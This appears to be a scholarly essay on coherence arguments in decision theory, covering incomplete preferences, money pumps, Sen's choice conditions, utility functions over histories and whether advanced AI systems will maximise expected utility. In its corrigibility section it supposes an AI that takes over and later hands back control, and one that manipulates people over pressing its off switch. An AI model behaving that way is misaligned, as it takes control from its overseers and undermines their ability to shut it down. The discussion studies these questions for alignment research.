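They use their vetoes to refuse both swaps, but each would be better off if they accepted both. So they should sign a contract in which each gives up one veto. The contract leaves the chance of ending up with anchovy at one half and replaces the one-half chance of mushroom with a one-half chance of pepperoni.

The contract needs adjusting when one swap is more likely than the other. If the chance of starting with anchovy is three quarters, giving up both vetoes lowers David's expected utility from 2.5 to 2.25. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by having David give up his veto with a probability of only one third. The chance of anchovy again stays the same, David's expected utility rises from 2.5 to 2.75, and John's rises from 1.25 to 1.5. They conclude that strongly incomplete preferences are unstable, because a system can always gain by filling some of the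 gaps. From this they infer that a system which avoids dominated strategies must maximise utility.

They list several weaknesses in their own argument. John and David ignore the future when they swap pizzas but consider it when they sign the contract. This makes more sense if a designer or a training process shapes the preferences beforehand. John and David must also agree about which offers are likely, or there may be no contract that both find attractive. And if a mushroom pizza is valuable because someone may later trade a sausage pizza for it, its value will change over time, so the contract has to specify a policy rather than a fixed ranking.

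Thornley objects that they consider only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, in which either member can veto any single swap. If the two members compared whole plans instead, they would never refuse both swaps, because each prefers accepting both to refusing both. They could still follow any of the other three plans, none of which is better for both members than another. Petersen makes the corresponding point about commitment. An agent that follows Dynamic Strong Maximality already has an undominated plan, so it would not strictly prefer to sign any contract. An agent therefore has an incentive to complete its preferences only if it chooses badly to begin with.

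Petersen also doubts that a committee is a good model of a single agent with gaps in its preferences. This objection seems less important, because the planning problem is the same whether the competing values belong to two people or one.

### Whether the gaps fill up

Even if the agent has no reason to complete its preferences, it might behave as though they were complete. Each of the three undominated pizza plans fits some complete ranking of the toppings. Accepting both swaps, for example, fits a ranking of pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom third. Refusing both is the only plan that fits no complete ranking. We should expect this from the complete class theorem, because an undominated plan has the highest expected utility for some weighting of John and David.

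Thornley denies that his policy makes an agent indistinguishable from one with complete preferences. An agent following the policy might swap A for B, swap B back for A, and then refuse to swap A for an improved B. If the first two swaps show indifference, an agent with complete preferences would have to accept the third. But an agent with foresight might have wanted A all along and taken a roundabout route, so this sequence alone doesn't prove that the agent's preferences are incomplete. Its choices from many separate menus would be better evidence, since they could show that it will still sometimes choose each option after one is slightly improved.

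This freedom shrinks when the agent can foresee all its choices at once. Suppose John and David face the equal-chance problem on two days, and accept only the anchovy swap on the first day and only the pepperoni swap on the second. Each day's plan is undominated by itself. But if their utilities add up over the two days, John gets 3.5 and David 4.5, when accepting both swaps on both days would have given them 4 and 5. To avoid dominated plans over a long series, they have to keep the same weights on John's and David's utilities throughout, as a single utility maximiser would.

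Some worry that an agent's choices will gradually fill the gaps in its preferences. Petersen calls this "trammelling" and argues that it does not happen when the agent knows its options. A mule that cannot compare hay with water may walk towards either. Once it is walking towards the hay, its destination is predictable, but it could have picked the water, and could do so on another occasion. Wentworth replied in a comment on the essay that the gaps are still filled, only at the start. Wentworth argued that the agent behaves as if its preferences were complete after it first chooses a plan, and that for many purposes this later behaviour is what matters.

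Both points seem right. John and David can pick any weights at the outset, so their preferences have gaps. An observer who watches only one foreseen series will still see them apply one set of weights, and can't predict from it which weights they would use in another series.

Unforeseen options, however, can close a gap because of the agent's history. Suppose the collector trades the egg and a dollar for the album, expecting no further offers, and the trader then offers to swap the album for the egg alone. To avoid ending up with less than she gave up, she must refuse, although she has no preference between the egg and the album. Petersen proves that no gap closes in this way if the new offers contain only outcomes that were available before. If they contain new outcomes, some gaps may close, but not all. When outcomes fall into classes and are comparable within a class but not across classes,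 the choice among the best members of the classes always stays open.

That last condition is strict, and the collector probably doesn't meet it. She can compare the album with the egg plus a million dollars, and the egg plus a million dollars with the egg alone, but not the album with the egg alone. Her outcomes don't divide into separate classes, so the guarantee doesn't apply to her. It suits an agent that refuses to trade between two kinds of outcome at any price.

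### Are there any coherence theorems?

Thornley argues that no theorem shows that an agent is liable to follow a dominated strategy unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. He goes through the results that others have cited as showing this.

| Result | Why Thornley thinks it falls short |
|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker–Jeffrey | They derive a representation from axioms and don't mention dominated strategies |
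| Dutch book arguments | They concern loss, but restrict only degrees of belief and how an agent updates them |
| Cox's theorem | It shows that degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities, and doesn't concern preferences or loss |
| Complete class theorem | It concerns dominated strategies, but assumes complete and transitive preferences from the start |
| Omohundro's 2007 derivation | It leaves out completeness and continuity |
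| Gustafsson's money pumps | Their conclusions depend on debatable assumptions about how agents choose, so they are not theorems |

Omohundro tried to derive the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem from the assumption that an agent has no vulnerabilities. According to Thornley, he wrongly assumed that preferences without cycles must rank every pair of options. The collector's preferences, for example, contain no cycle but don't rank the album against the egg. For gambles, Omohundro relied on a simplified version of a 1987 argument by the economist Jerry Green, which assumes every axiom except independence.

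Some critics objected to this definition of "coherence theorem". They would apply the term to any result of the form "if you avoid this kind of self-defeating behaviour, we can describe you as coherent in that way", which they thought obviously included von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. They argued that the name for a group of theorems shouldn't depend on whether a particular argument using them succeeds. Thornley answered that people can use the name as they like, but that on any reading, either the theorem needed to predict expected-utility maximisation doesn't exist or the existing theorems don't support the prediction.

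Another critic offered the following argument as a counterexample to Thornley's claim. If your preferences form a cycle, a trader can charge you a penny for each swap. If your preferences have a gap, meaning that you have no preference between two options, the trader will swap them in whichever direction helps to complete a cycle, and you won't object. So an agent that avoids loss has complete and transitive preferences, and the complete class theorem then implies that it maximizes expected utility.

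This argument assumes that the agent accepts any swap it has no preference against. Such an agent will lose its dollar, so there is a true theorem about agents of that kind. But under Thornley's policy the collector refuses the second swap, and Petersen's theorems show that agents with incomplete preferences can avoid dominated plans in general. The money-pump argument against cyclic preferences has a similar limitation, since it works against the myopic recruit but not against one who foresees the dean's offers.

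The last step also fails, because the complete class theorem assumes numerical utilities and a particular way of valuing a coin toss, and completeness and transitivity provide neither.

The substantive question is whether an agent needs complete preferences to avoid dominated strategies, and Thornley seems to be right that it doesn't. Whether to call von Neumann and Morgenstern's result, or a theorem about agents that accept every harmless-looking swap, a coherence theorem is a question about words. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites Thornley and Petersen in arguing that a rational agent need not maximise expected utility. Wentworth and Lorell's argument still holds in a narrower form, for an agent that plans a whole series of choices in advance and values the results by adding them up. Such an agent will act throughout the series as if it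 had one utility function, though its preferences need not determine which one.

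## Agents that choose outcomes under certainty

Suppose an agent knows that it will get whichever outcome it picks from a menu. Independence and continuity are about mixtures, so they don't apply to menus that contain only sure outcomes. Coherence requires only that the agent's picks from different menus fit a single ranking.

### Twenty-four ways to order dinner

A restaurant serves some or all of three dishes: chicken, steak and frogs' legs. A diner always orders exactly one dish and gets what she orders. Three menus offer two dishes and one offers all three, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 possible patterns of orders. The table gives three of them.

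| Menu | First diner | Second diner | Third diner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken, steak | chicken | chicken | chicken |
| Steak, frogs' legs | steak | steak | steak |
| Chicken, frogs' legs | chicken | chicken | frogs' legs |
| All three | chicken | steak | chicken |

Only the first diner's orders fit a strict ranking. Three dishes have six strict rankings, and each produces a different pattern because any two rankings disagree about some pair. So 6 of the 24 patterns fit a ranking. In another 6, including the third diner's, the choices between pairs form a cycle. In the remaining 12, the choices between pairs fit a ranking, but the diner doesn't order its top dish when all three are available.

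The proportion of choice patterns that fit a strict ranking falls quickly as outcomes are added. Giarlotta, Petralia and Watson (2022), in *Bounded rationality is rare*, count the patterns by multiplying together the sizes of all the menus. Four outcomes give six menus of two, four of three and one of four, so there are 2⁶ × 3⁴ × 4 = 20,736 patterns. Only 24 of them, or one in 864, fit a strict ranking. With five outcomes, 120 of about 310 billion patterns fit.

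So a consistent ranking is a demanding requirement, but these fractions don't measure how likely an agent is to meet it. A machine that gives each option a fixed score and picks the highest will always meet it, as long as there are no ties. People often meet it too. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (Akgün and Gerasimou, 2026) analysed two experiments, one with 11 menus drawn from four alternatives and one with 16 menus drawn from five. In both, most people's choices fitted a strict ranking perfectly. Random choices in the first experiment would have had a one in 864 chance of fitting one.

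### The conditions behind the ranking

Under the economist Amartya Sen's contraction condition, also called property alpha, an agent that picks x from a menu also picks x from any smaller part of that menu that contains x. The second diner violates this condition by ordering steak from the full menu but chicken when the frogs' legs are gone. The third diner also violates it, by ordering chicken from the full menu but frogs' legs when the steak is gone.

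If an agent always picks one outcome and we know its pick from every menu, alpha is all we need to construct a ranking that matches its picks. We put its pick from the full menu first, remove that outcome, put its pick from the rest second, and so on. If x is the highest-ranked outcome on a menu, everything else on that menu was still available when the agent picked x for the ranking. By alpha, the agent picks x from that menu too.

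The weak axiom of revealed preference is equivalent to alpha here. It requires that if an agent ever picks x when y is available, it never picks y when x is available. If an agent violated this, alpha would require it to pick both x and y from the menu {x, y}.

Alpha does not guarantee a complete and transitive ranking when an agent may find several options acceptable. The collector who cannot compare her album with the Fabergé egg satisfies alpha if she accepts any option unless another on the menu is better. But she violates Sen's second condition, beta, which requires that if two options are both acceptable on a menu, adding options must leave both acceptable or neither. She would accept either the album or the egg, but if we add the egg with a dollar to the menu, the album remains acceptable and the egg alone does not. *On Locally Rationalizable Social Choice Functions* (2022) lists the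 theorem that a complete and transitive ranking exists exactly when choices satisfy alpha and beta-plus, which is equivalent to beta if alpha holds.

Violating these conditions isn't obviously a mistake. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa described someone like the second diner in 1957. She may take frogs' legs on the menu as a sign of a good kitchen, and so trust it with a steak. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences*, some people dismiss such cases because Sen's conditions were meant only for menu changes that give the agent no information about the options. The entry calls it doubtful that we can identify those changes without using conditions much like Sen's. But dismissing the cases this way works for an agent that picks outcomes, because a good steak and a bad steak are different outcomes and the agent knows which one it is getting.

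The third diner may have a ranking that isn't apparent from her orders. Perhaps she likes chicken best and frogs' legs least, but overlooks the chicken when the menu doesn't include steak. Or perhaps she likes frogs' legs best and steak least, but rules out frogs' legs whenever steak is available. Akgün and Gerasimou find eleven explanations of the first kind and twelve of the second for this pattern of orders.

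We also have to follow the same diner from menu to menu. *Irrational Random Utility Models* (Caliari and Petri, 2024) describes a population where half the people order like the second diner and the other half do the same with chicken and steak swapped. Nobody's orders fit a ranking, but the totals for each menu are the same as in a population where everyone ranks frogs' legs last and half prefer chicken to steak.

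Arif Ahmed argues in *Rational choice* that rationality requires neither alpha nor beta, nor even transitive preferences. An agent fails his test if some series of decisions could lead it to an outcome it would not have accepted from the full list of possible outcomes. Someone with the third diner's cyclic preferences between pairs can pass this test if she would accept either chicken or steak from the full menu.

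But an agent that always picks a single outcome cannot pass if it violates alpha. Suppose the second diner must choose between a restaurant that serves chicken and steak and one that serves chicken and frogs' legs. She would order steak if all three dishes were on the menu, but she will order chicken at either restaurant, so she cannot get the steak even though nobody is stopping her. The same problem can be set up for any agent that picks x from a large menu but not from a smaller one that contains it. One restaurant serves the smaller menu, and the other serves everything on the large menu except x. So for agents that always pick a single outcome, there is an argument from self-defeat for having a ranking that doesn't involve money or probability.

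### What the ranking leaves open

If an agent's ranking of finitely many outcomes is complete and transitive, we can represent it by ordinal utilities, which are numbers where only the order matters. With infinitely many outcomes, such numbers may not exist. Gérard Debreu showed this for someone who compares bundles of two goods by the amount of the first good and uses the amount of the second only to break ties.

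Suppose one diner has utilities of 10 for chicken, 9 for steak and 0 for frogs' legs, and another has utilities of 10, 1 and 0. They order the same dish from every menu, so their choices among sure outcomes can't reveal how their utilities differ. But if a waiter offers each of them steak or a coin toss between chicken and frogs' legs, the first takes the steak and the second takes the toss, because the toss has an expected utility of 5 for both.

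Choices between certain outcomes don't reveal probabilities either. If the walker could pick "free and dry" directly, she would pick it whether she thought rain was certain or impossible. Her degrees of belief might even violate the laws of probability, as the mountaineer's did, without affecting her choice.

An agent that chooses only among certain outcomes can also violate independence without its choices showing it. Someone with Allais's preferences ranks 500 million francs above 100 million, and 100 million above nothing. Someone who follows Buchak's theory does too, and an expected-utility maximiser might, so all three can make the same choices among certain outcomes. Gustafsson's money pump for independence requires gambles, so it cannot cost any of them money here. Someone who violates continuity by refusing to take any risk of death for ten dollars also shows no sign of it, because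 she takes the ten dollars if she can have them for certain.

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) argues that AI systems should have utility functions, partly because these can express any complete and transitive preferences among outcomes. This is true for finite sets, to which he restricts his definitions. But a function that expresses only this ranking is not enough for a system to choose between actions whose outcomes are uncertain.

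### An agent with only one menu

An observer must see an agent choose from many menus to discover even its ranking of the outcomes. An agent that can reach every outcome always chooses from the same menu, the full set. If it cares only about the final state that its choices lead to, a series of choices may amount to a single pick from this menu, which reveals only its favourite. With five outcomes, each possible favourite is at the top of 24 of the 120 strict rankings. No such pick could violate alpha or the weak axiom, because both compare picks from different menus.

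An agent that chooses outcomes under certainty doesn't need a complete ranking to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* points out that someone who prefers A to B, C, D and E need not rank the other four. The entry also discusses an argument that preferences must be transitive because they should guide choice. A cycle among three options leaves the agent with no best one, but guiding choice requires much less than transitivity. If the agent prefers A to everything else, it can still pick A even if its preferences among B, C and D form a cycle. Hibbard is therefore too strict when he claims that preferences must be complete and transitive to support the choice of a most preferred outcome.

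### Complete outcomes as events

Bolker's theorem requires an atomless algebra, which contains no event as specific as a complete possible world, so the theorem doesn't cover an agent that picks one. It also doesn't apply if we build the events from a finite list of worlds, because the resulting algebra has atoms.

In Samet and Schmeidler's theory, however, an outcome can be an event such as "the paper is accepted" rather than a complete world, and the agent would pick it by making it true. But the agent's desirabilities and probabilities affect its ranking mainly through events that combine outcomes, such as "accepted or rejected". By the averaging axiom, an agent that prefers acceptance to rejection ranks this combined event below "accepted". If the agent can make "accepted" true, it will never choose the combined event, so we will not learn how much worse it finds that event.

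### When control is nearly complete

One reply is that no real agent can choose outcomes with certainty. A diner who orders steak cannot be sure what the kitchen will produce, so she is choosing among lotteries or events, and the theorems apply to her.

Even under uncertainty, a ranking of gambles can violate expected utility only if some of the gambles share prizes. If three gambles have no prizes in common, an expected-utility maximiser could rank them in any order, because we can choose the utilities of each gamble's prizes separately. Allais's choices conflict with expected utility only because the same prizes appear in several options with different probabilities.

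The reply also becomes weaker as control improves. Suppose each order succeeds with a probability of at least 99%, and a failed order may produce any dish. Put the diner's utilities on a scale from 0 for the worst dish to 1 for the best. Ordering x then has an expected utility of at least 0.99u(x), and ordering y has one of at most 0.99u(y) + 0.01. An expected-utility maximiser will therefore order x if

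u(x) − u(y) > 0.01/0.99 ≈ 0.0101.

So she departs from her ranking only when the values of two dishes differ by less than about 1% of the scale. The two diners who value steak at 9 and 1 still order the same dishes. We could tell them apart by offering a choice between steak for certain and chicken with some risk of frogs' legs, but only if that risk were between 10% and 90%.

An agent also loses less by ignoring the uncertainty. A diner who always followed her ranking, as if orders never failed, would lose at most 0.01 in expected utility on each choice. These losses could add up over many choices, but for any one choice the reason to calculate expected utilities disappears as control becomes complete.

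A small risk can still matter if one outcome is far worse than the rest. Suppose chicken is worth 10 and steak 9, but chicken carries a 1% risk of food poisoning, which is worth −10,000. Ordering the chicken then has an expected utility of

0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−10,000) = −90.1,

so the diner should order the steak. This is consistent with the calculation above, because on a scale that runs from food poisoning to chicken, the two dishes are only about 0.0001 apart. An agent that fails one time in a hundred, and might cause a catastrophe when it does, still has to weigh probabilities against utilities. How it treats small risks, including whether it satisfies independence and continuity, can then change what it does.

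An agent that fully controls an event may still be unsure how good the event will be. If Eve could guarantee that the journal accepts her paper, but cared about what acceptance leads to, her choice would depend on her beliefs as much as if the editor might reject it. So the reply restores much of the argument for agents that control only part of what they care about, but little of it for agents that control nearly everything they care about, unless the remaining risk includes something catastrophic.

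## What may count as an outcome

The second diner ordered steak from the full menu but chicken when the frogs' legs were gone. No ranking of the three dishes fits both orders. But if steak from a menu with frogs' legs and steak from a menu without them count as different outcomes, she never faced the same pair of outcomes twice, so her orders can't conflict.

If we count the same dish on different menus as different outcomes, there are nine outcomes, because three menus offer two dishes and one offers three. Each outcome appears on only one menu, so whatever a diner orders, we can rank the four outcomes she picks above the five she doesn't. All 24 possible patterns of orders then fit a ranking, instead of 6.

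### A utility function for any behaviour

The same construction works for behaviour over time. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that rates that history above all others. For example, the function could assign 1 to the history that occurs and 0 to every other. Under such a function, the recruit who paid the dean $60 to get back to his original contract did as well as he could.

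In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah gave a version that covers an agent's whole policy, meaning what it would do after every possible history, including those that never happen. At each step, the agent gets one point if it takes the action the policy prescribes after the history so far, and nothing otherwise. Following the policy earns a point every time, so no other policy can earn more. Chance makes no difference, because the agent gets the point for its action whatever happens next.

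The construction needs a small change if some actions end the process early. Suppose the policy is to press an off switch at step 3 of 10, which earns three points. An agent that skipped the switch once and then followed the policy might earn nine. We can prevent this by giving no more points after the agent first departs from the policy.

Shah's examples include a robot that twitches constantly and an agent that always takes the action whose name begins with "A". Both maximise expected utility for some utility function, but neither seems to have a goal, and it is unclear what exploiting them would mean. Shah concludes that coherence alone doesn't show that an intelligent system pursues goals. He thinks people may well build systems that do, but that this claim needs a separate argument.

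We can't use a utility function of this kind to predict anything, because we have to know what the agent does before we can write the function down. It is also usually enormous. An agent that moves among three states for ten steps has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible histories, so a utility function on histories can need that many numbers, while one on the final state needs only three. Accepting only simple utility functions would be an extra assumption, and it wouldn't exclude the robot, because "one point for each twitch" is very simple.

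Some utility functions on histories are also natural. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, a restaurant customer keeps paying a cent to swap one pizza for another, and the swaps keep bringing him back to the pizza he started with. Steven Byrnes observes in *Consequentialism & corrigibility* that this is self-defeating only if the customer cares which pizza he ends up with. If he enjoys making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen, he is buying cheap entertainment. AI Impacts makes a similar point that an airline hasn't money-pumped a tourist who flies home after a holiday, even though she is back where she started with less money.

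### Broome's condition

Broome's traveller prefers staying at home to Rome, Rome to the mountains, and the mountains to staying at home. He could explain that staying at home is cowardly only when he is turning down the mountains. Staying at home is then two different outcomes, and his preferences fit a ranking:

1. Home, having turned down Rome
2. Rome
3. The mountains
4. Home, having turned down the mountains

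People use the same kind of redescription to defend Allais's choices and Garrabrant's couple.

Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, used this to object to moderate Humeanism, the common view that reason requires our preferences to be coherent but otherwise lets us prefer whatever we like. If any difference at all can make two outcomes distinct, transitivity excludes nothing, and the moderate view becomes an extreme one that permits every set of preferences.

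Broome proposes treating outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. If cowardice is a good reason to think worse of staying at home, the traveller's preferences don't form a cycle. If the only difference is which brochure the travel agent showed him, he has to count both outcomes as staying at home, and his preferences do form a cycle. This gives transitivity some content again, but only by relying on a judgement about which preferences are rational, and a moderate Humean wanted to avoid such judgements.

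*Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2018) defends the moderate view. It argues that standard decision theory already assumes that the description of a decision problem captures everything relevant. If what is relevant depends on what the traveller cares about, we could ask him whether he minds being a coward. That seems reasonable for people who can answer honestly. His choices alone can't show whether he minds, because nobody can offer him a choice between staying at home after turning down only Rome and staying at home after turning down only the mountains.

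Broome's condition is less useful for predicting what an agent will do. A machine might irrationally care about the brochure, and its behaviour would then depend on a distinction that Broome doesn't allow.

### Values on final states only

Another approach is to fix the outcomes in advance. In 2024 Wentworth and Lorell proved a toy theorem about an agent whose state and action at each step determine its next state. The agent's policy specifies an action for every state at every time. Each state has a value at the final time T, and nothing earlier has any value of its own.

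Suppose an agent can move between any of three states, A, B and C, or stay where it is, and its policy is always to stay. If it starts in A, it ends in A, although it could have ended in B or C. So if this policy is optimal, A must be at least as good as B and C. The same reasoning applies when the agent starts in B or C, so all three states must have the same value. Every policy is then optimal, which is why Wentworth and Lorell call this case trivial.

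There are 27 policies for the last move, since the agent may be in any of three states and can move to any of three. In 6 of them, it ends in a different state from each starting state, and these policies are optimal only if all three final states have equal value. The other 21 are optimal for some values that distinguish between the final states, and in 3 of these the agent always ends in the same state.

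The moves before the last one are unconstrained in this example. The agent can go in circles until then, because its last move can still take it to the best state. Earlier moves matter only if they make some of the final states unreachable.

The proof goes as follows.

1. Work backwards from the end. Let V(s, T) be the value of s as a final state. At earlier times, V(s, t) is the highest V(s′, t + 1) among the states s′ that the agent can reach from s in one step. This is a simple case of the Bellman equation, which is the standard tool for problems with many steps. A policy is optimal exactly when it always moves to a reachable state with the highest V.

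2. Suppose the policy moves to X from one state and to Y from another at the same time step, although it could have reached either from both. Wentworth and Lorell call this an inconsistent revealed preference. If the policy is optimal, the first move implies that V is at least as high for X as for Y, and the second implies the reverse, so the two are equal.

3. V for X is the value of the final state that the policy eventually reaches from X, and likewise for Y. So those two final states have equal values.

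4. These equalities can form chains. If they connect all the final states, every final state has the same value.

5. If they don't, the final states fall into two or more groups. Rank the groups so that the policy always ends in the highest group it can reach, and use each group's position as its value. The policy is optimal for these values, and they are not all equal.

### A gap in the last step

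Step 5 requires that the policy's choices between groups never form a cycle. Wentworth and Lorell say a cycle would be another inconsistent preference, but their definition covers only two states at a time. Suppose the agent has one move left and is in one of three places, P, Q or R.

| Place | Final states it can reach | Where the policy goes |
|---|---|---|
| P | A or B | A |
| Q | B or C | B |
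| R | C or A | C |

No pair of final states comes up twice, so there is no inconsistency of the kind defined in step 2. But the policy is optimal only if A is at least as good as B, B at least as good as C, and C at least as good as A, which again makes all three equal. So, contrary to the theorem, a policy can fit only trivial values without having a chain of pairwise inconsistencies.

The gap is easy to fix. Whenever the policy moves to X but could have moved to Y, we draw an arrow from the final state it reaches from X to the one it would reach from Y. The first final state must be at least as good as the second. Final states on the same loop of arrows must therefore have equal values, so we group them together, and the arrows between groups then form no cycle. The corrected theorem is that a policy fits only trivial values exactly when we can follow arrows from every final state to every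 other. In an earlier essay, Wentworth treated such a cycle directly, with a policy that picks a cookie over a pizza, a pizza over a carrot and a carrot over a cookie.

### No exploiter, and no loss

Wentworth and Lorell point out that their theorem needs no trades and no exploiter. That is an advantage over money-pump arguments, but the theorem doesn't show that an agent loses anything by violating its condition.

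Take Thornley's collector. If she inherited the album she may swap it for the egg, but if she gave up the egg and a dollar for it, she keeps it. An agent in the toy theorem has no memory apart from the state, so suppose the state records how she got the album, while the value of a final state depends only on what she owns. Her policy sometimes leaves her with

- the egg, when she could have had the album
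- the album, when she could have had the egg and a dollar
- the egg and a dollar, when she could have had the egg alone.

These choices form a loop, so her policy maximises a utility function over what she owns at the end only if that function trivially rates all three equally. The theorem correctly implies this, but her strategy isn't dominated, because she never ends up with anything worse than she could have had.

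The theorem alone doesn't rule out the recruit's behaviour either. If the final state consists of his contract and his bank balance, always paying the dean is optimal if he would rather have less money. To call it a mistake, we have to add that he wants money. In a discussion of his argument, Shah accepted that coherence has consequences once we assume that an agent can use certain resources to get other things it wants and doesn't care how it uses them.

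The theorem also leaves out uncertainty. We could easily extend it so that chance affects which state comes next, but the proof fails if the agent doesn't know what state it is in. The value of its position then depends on what it knows, and it may act just to record information for later. Wentworth and Lorell would also like to derive the agent's probabilities along with its values, which the toy theorem doesn't do.

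They expect the result to hold approximately when a policy is only close to optimal. In the example with three states, if the policy of staying put is within some small amount ε of optimal, then the values of the three states can differ by at most ε.

### Rewards along the way

The theorem has content only because nothing before the end has any value. Wentworth shows this by adding a reward r at each step. If the reward depends on the current state and time, the Bellman equation becomes

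V(s, t) = r(s, t) + max V(s′, t + 1),

where the maximum is over the states s′ that the agent can reach next. We can rearrange it:

r(s, t) = V(s, t) − max V(s′, t + 1).

So we can start with any numbers for V and calculate rewards that make them correct. Suppose A, B and C are worth 10, 4 and 0 as final states, and the agent can move freely between them. If only the final state matters, each should have a V of 10 one step before the end, because the agent can still get to A. But suppose the agent has learned 10, 4 and 12 instead, perhaps because someone persuaded it that C was a good place to be. The numbers for B and C are then wrong if only the final state matters, but correct if being in B at that time carries a reward of −6 and being in C a reward of 2.

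Rewards that depend only on the state can't make staying put strictly better than moving in both of two states, A and B, because A would have to be worth both more and less than B. If rewards can also depend on the action, a point for staying makes it better in both states. In general, a large enough reward for doing whatever the policy prescribes will outweigh everything that comes later, so every policy is optimal for some rewards. A system that acts on stored values therefore always maximises some sum of rewards, even if its values are corrupted.

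Wentworth concludes that coherence constrains agents mainly when they act now for the sake of something far away, such as a state in the distant future. That seems right if the distant state is all the agent cares about. But an agent that always stays put may dislike moving, which is an ordinary preference about what happens along the way.

### Caring about the path and the end

A commenter on Wentworth's earlier essay objected that there are options besides pursuing a distant goal and behaving like a rock. Someone may want to get out of debt eventually and also to act honourably in the meantime. Byrnes relies on such mixed preferences in his proposal for a corrigible AI, one that lets people switch it off or change its goals but doesn't try to get itself switched off.

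His AI would give each plan two scores, one for how well it fits the idea that there will ultimately be lots of paperclips and one for how well it fits the idea that humans will remain in control. It would then choose a plan that does well on both. The first idea can be turned into a ranking of future states, but the second can't, because an AI could take control now and hand it back at the end.

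Here is an example with made-up numbers. Suppose that each paperclip is worth 1 and keeping people in control throughout is worth 50.

| Plan | Paperclips | People in control at the end | People in control throughout | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 100 | yes | yes | 150 |
| Take over, then hand back control | 120 | yes | no | 120 |
| The same, but with fewer paperclips | 100 | yes | no | 100 |

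The AI chooses to cooperate. It prefers the first plan to the third, so if the final states in those two rows are otherwise identical, no utility function on final states fits its preferences. An outcome for this AI is a number of paperclips together with a fact about how it made them. Coherence constrains its choices among such outcomes in the usual way. For example, if it chose 100 paperclips over 90, 90 over 80 and 80 over 100, with people in control throughout each time, its choices would form a cycle.

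Byrnes accepts that an AI that cares only about future states will be better at bringing them about, so his AI would make fewer paperclips than one that cared only about paperclips. *Foom and doom 2* discusses an argument that an AI with mixed preferences would come to care only about future states as it reflected on those preferences.

A commenter on Byrnes's proposal doubted that it is enough to treat whole histories as outcomes. People want an AI that would stop if they pressed the off switch, whether or not they ever press it. If the AI merely prefers histories in which it stops when someone presses the switch, it may try to manipulate people into pressing or not pressing the switch. Byrnes replied that we could score each history from the outside and mark it down for manipulation. The commenter thought this might work but saw a difficulty, since the history would include the reasoning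 the AI uses to choose it. If the commenter is right, the AI's preferences may have to cover what it would do in various situations as well as what happens.

### Settling what the agent cares about

Before we can use coherence to predict an agent's behaviour, we have to decide what its utility function is defined over. If we describe outcomes too narrowly, we will mistake the restaurant customer's enjoyment for incoherence, but if we distinguish between them too finely, anything he does will count as coherent.

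None of the representation theorems determines what may count as an outcome. Von Neumann and Morgenstern start with a given set of outcomes, Savage with given outcomes and states, and Bolker with a given algebra of events. Samet and Schmeidler come closest, since they recover Eve's outcomes from her preferences. But they need to know how she ranks every event, and her choices reveal only a small part of that ranking.

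Experiments can provide some of the missing evidence. To test whether an agent cares only about the final state, we can offer it two routes to the same one. If it reliably gives something up to take one route over the other, it also cares about the route. The test still relies on our judgement that the two final states are the same in every way that matters to the agent, including any record of how it got there.

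## Whether artificial agents will have coherent preferences

People who worry about advanced AI have used coherence to predict how systems that don't yet exist will behave. Katja Grace, who wrote the AI Impacts essay on coherence arguments, reconstructs the prediction in roughly these steps:

1. An agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies.
2. Advanced AI systems will mostly avoid dominated strategies, because their makers, their own efforts and competition will all have pushed them to choose well.
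3. So advanced AI systems will come close to maximising expected utility.
4. Maximising expected utility amounts to pursuing a goal, and a capable system with a goal that people don't share would be dangerous.

Step 1 is false as stated, since an agent with incomplete preferences can also avoid dominated strategies. But the prediction could still be true if something else pushes capable systems towards maximizing expected utility.

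### Why a capable system might look coherent

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky presents coherence as avoiding choices that defeat one's own goals. Suppose, in one of his examples, that a hospital with a fixed budget pays $1 million for a transplant that saves one life, and turns down two treatments that would each save a life for $500,000. It could have saved an extra life with the same money. Leaving aside sums too small to pay for anything, the hospital can avoid every mistake of this kind only if it spends as though a life had a single price. This follows as long as the administrators care how many people they save, even if they hate the idea of such a price.

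Yudkowsky claims that a sufficiently optimised agent will appear coherent to us. If people could see it wasting something it wanted, the process that made it so capable would probably have found and removed the flaw. The claim allows for mistakes that only a more capable observer could spot.

Wei Dai has pointed out ways optimisation might fail to remove incoherence. No training process covers every situation, so a system may behave incoherently in situations unlike those it was trained for. Computation also costs money, so designers may accept some inconsistency to keep a system cheap. The philosopher Adam Bales likewise stresses the drawbacks of becoming coherent. If these drawbacks matter, we should expect coherence mainly where mistakes are serious or frequent.

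Designers may also not want a system that is coherent across everything it does. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest building tool-like systems whose preferences are coherent only locally and are not represented by any single utility function.

### From coherence to goals

Rohin Shah objected to step 4 on the grounds that any behaviour maximises some utility function. Grace replied that this shows only that coherence never makes a behaviour impossible. Coherence could still make some behaviours much more likely than others.

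Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, turn a similar idea into a measure. They ask how much more likely a policy is to result from picking rewards at random and then finding a good policy for them than from picking a policy at random. The earlier agent with three states has 27 policies for its last move, so each has a 1 in 27 chance of being picked at random. If we instead pick values for the final states at random and give the agent the best policy for those values, it heads for the same state wherever it starts. Only three policies do that, so each has a 1 in 3 chance. Seeing an agent follow one of these three therefore favours, by a factor of nine, the explanation that its policy was chosen to suit randomly picked values over the explanation that the policy itself was picked at random.

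This answer to Shah depends on how we draw the rewards. If we gave every move its own random value, all 27 policies would be equally likely again, and we would learn nothing from the agent's behaviour. So the answer works only if we assume something about what agents tend to care about. Xu and Rivera experimented with small random environments and an older language model, and they call their evidence preliminary.

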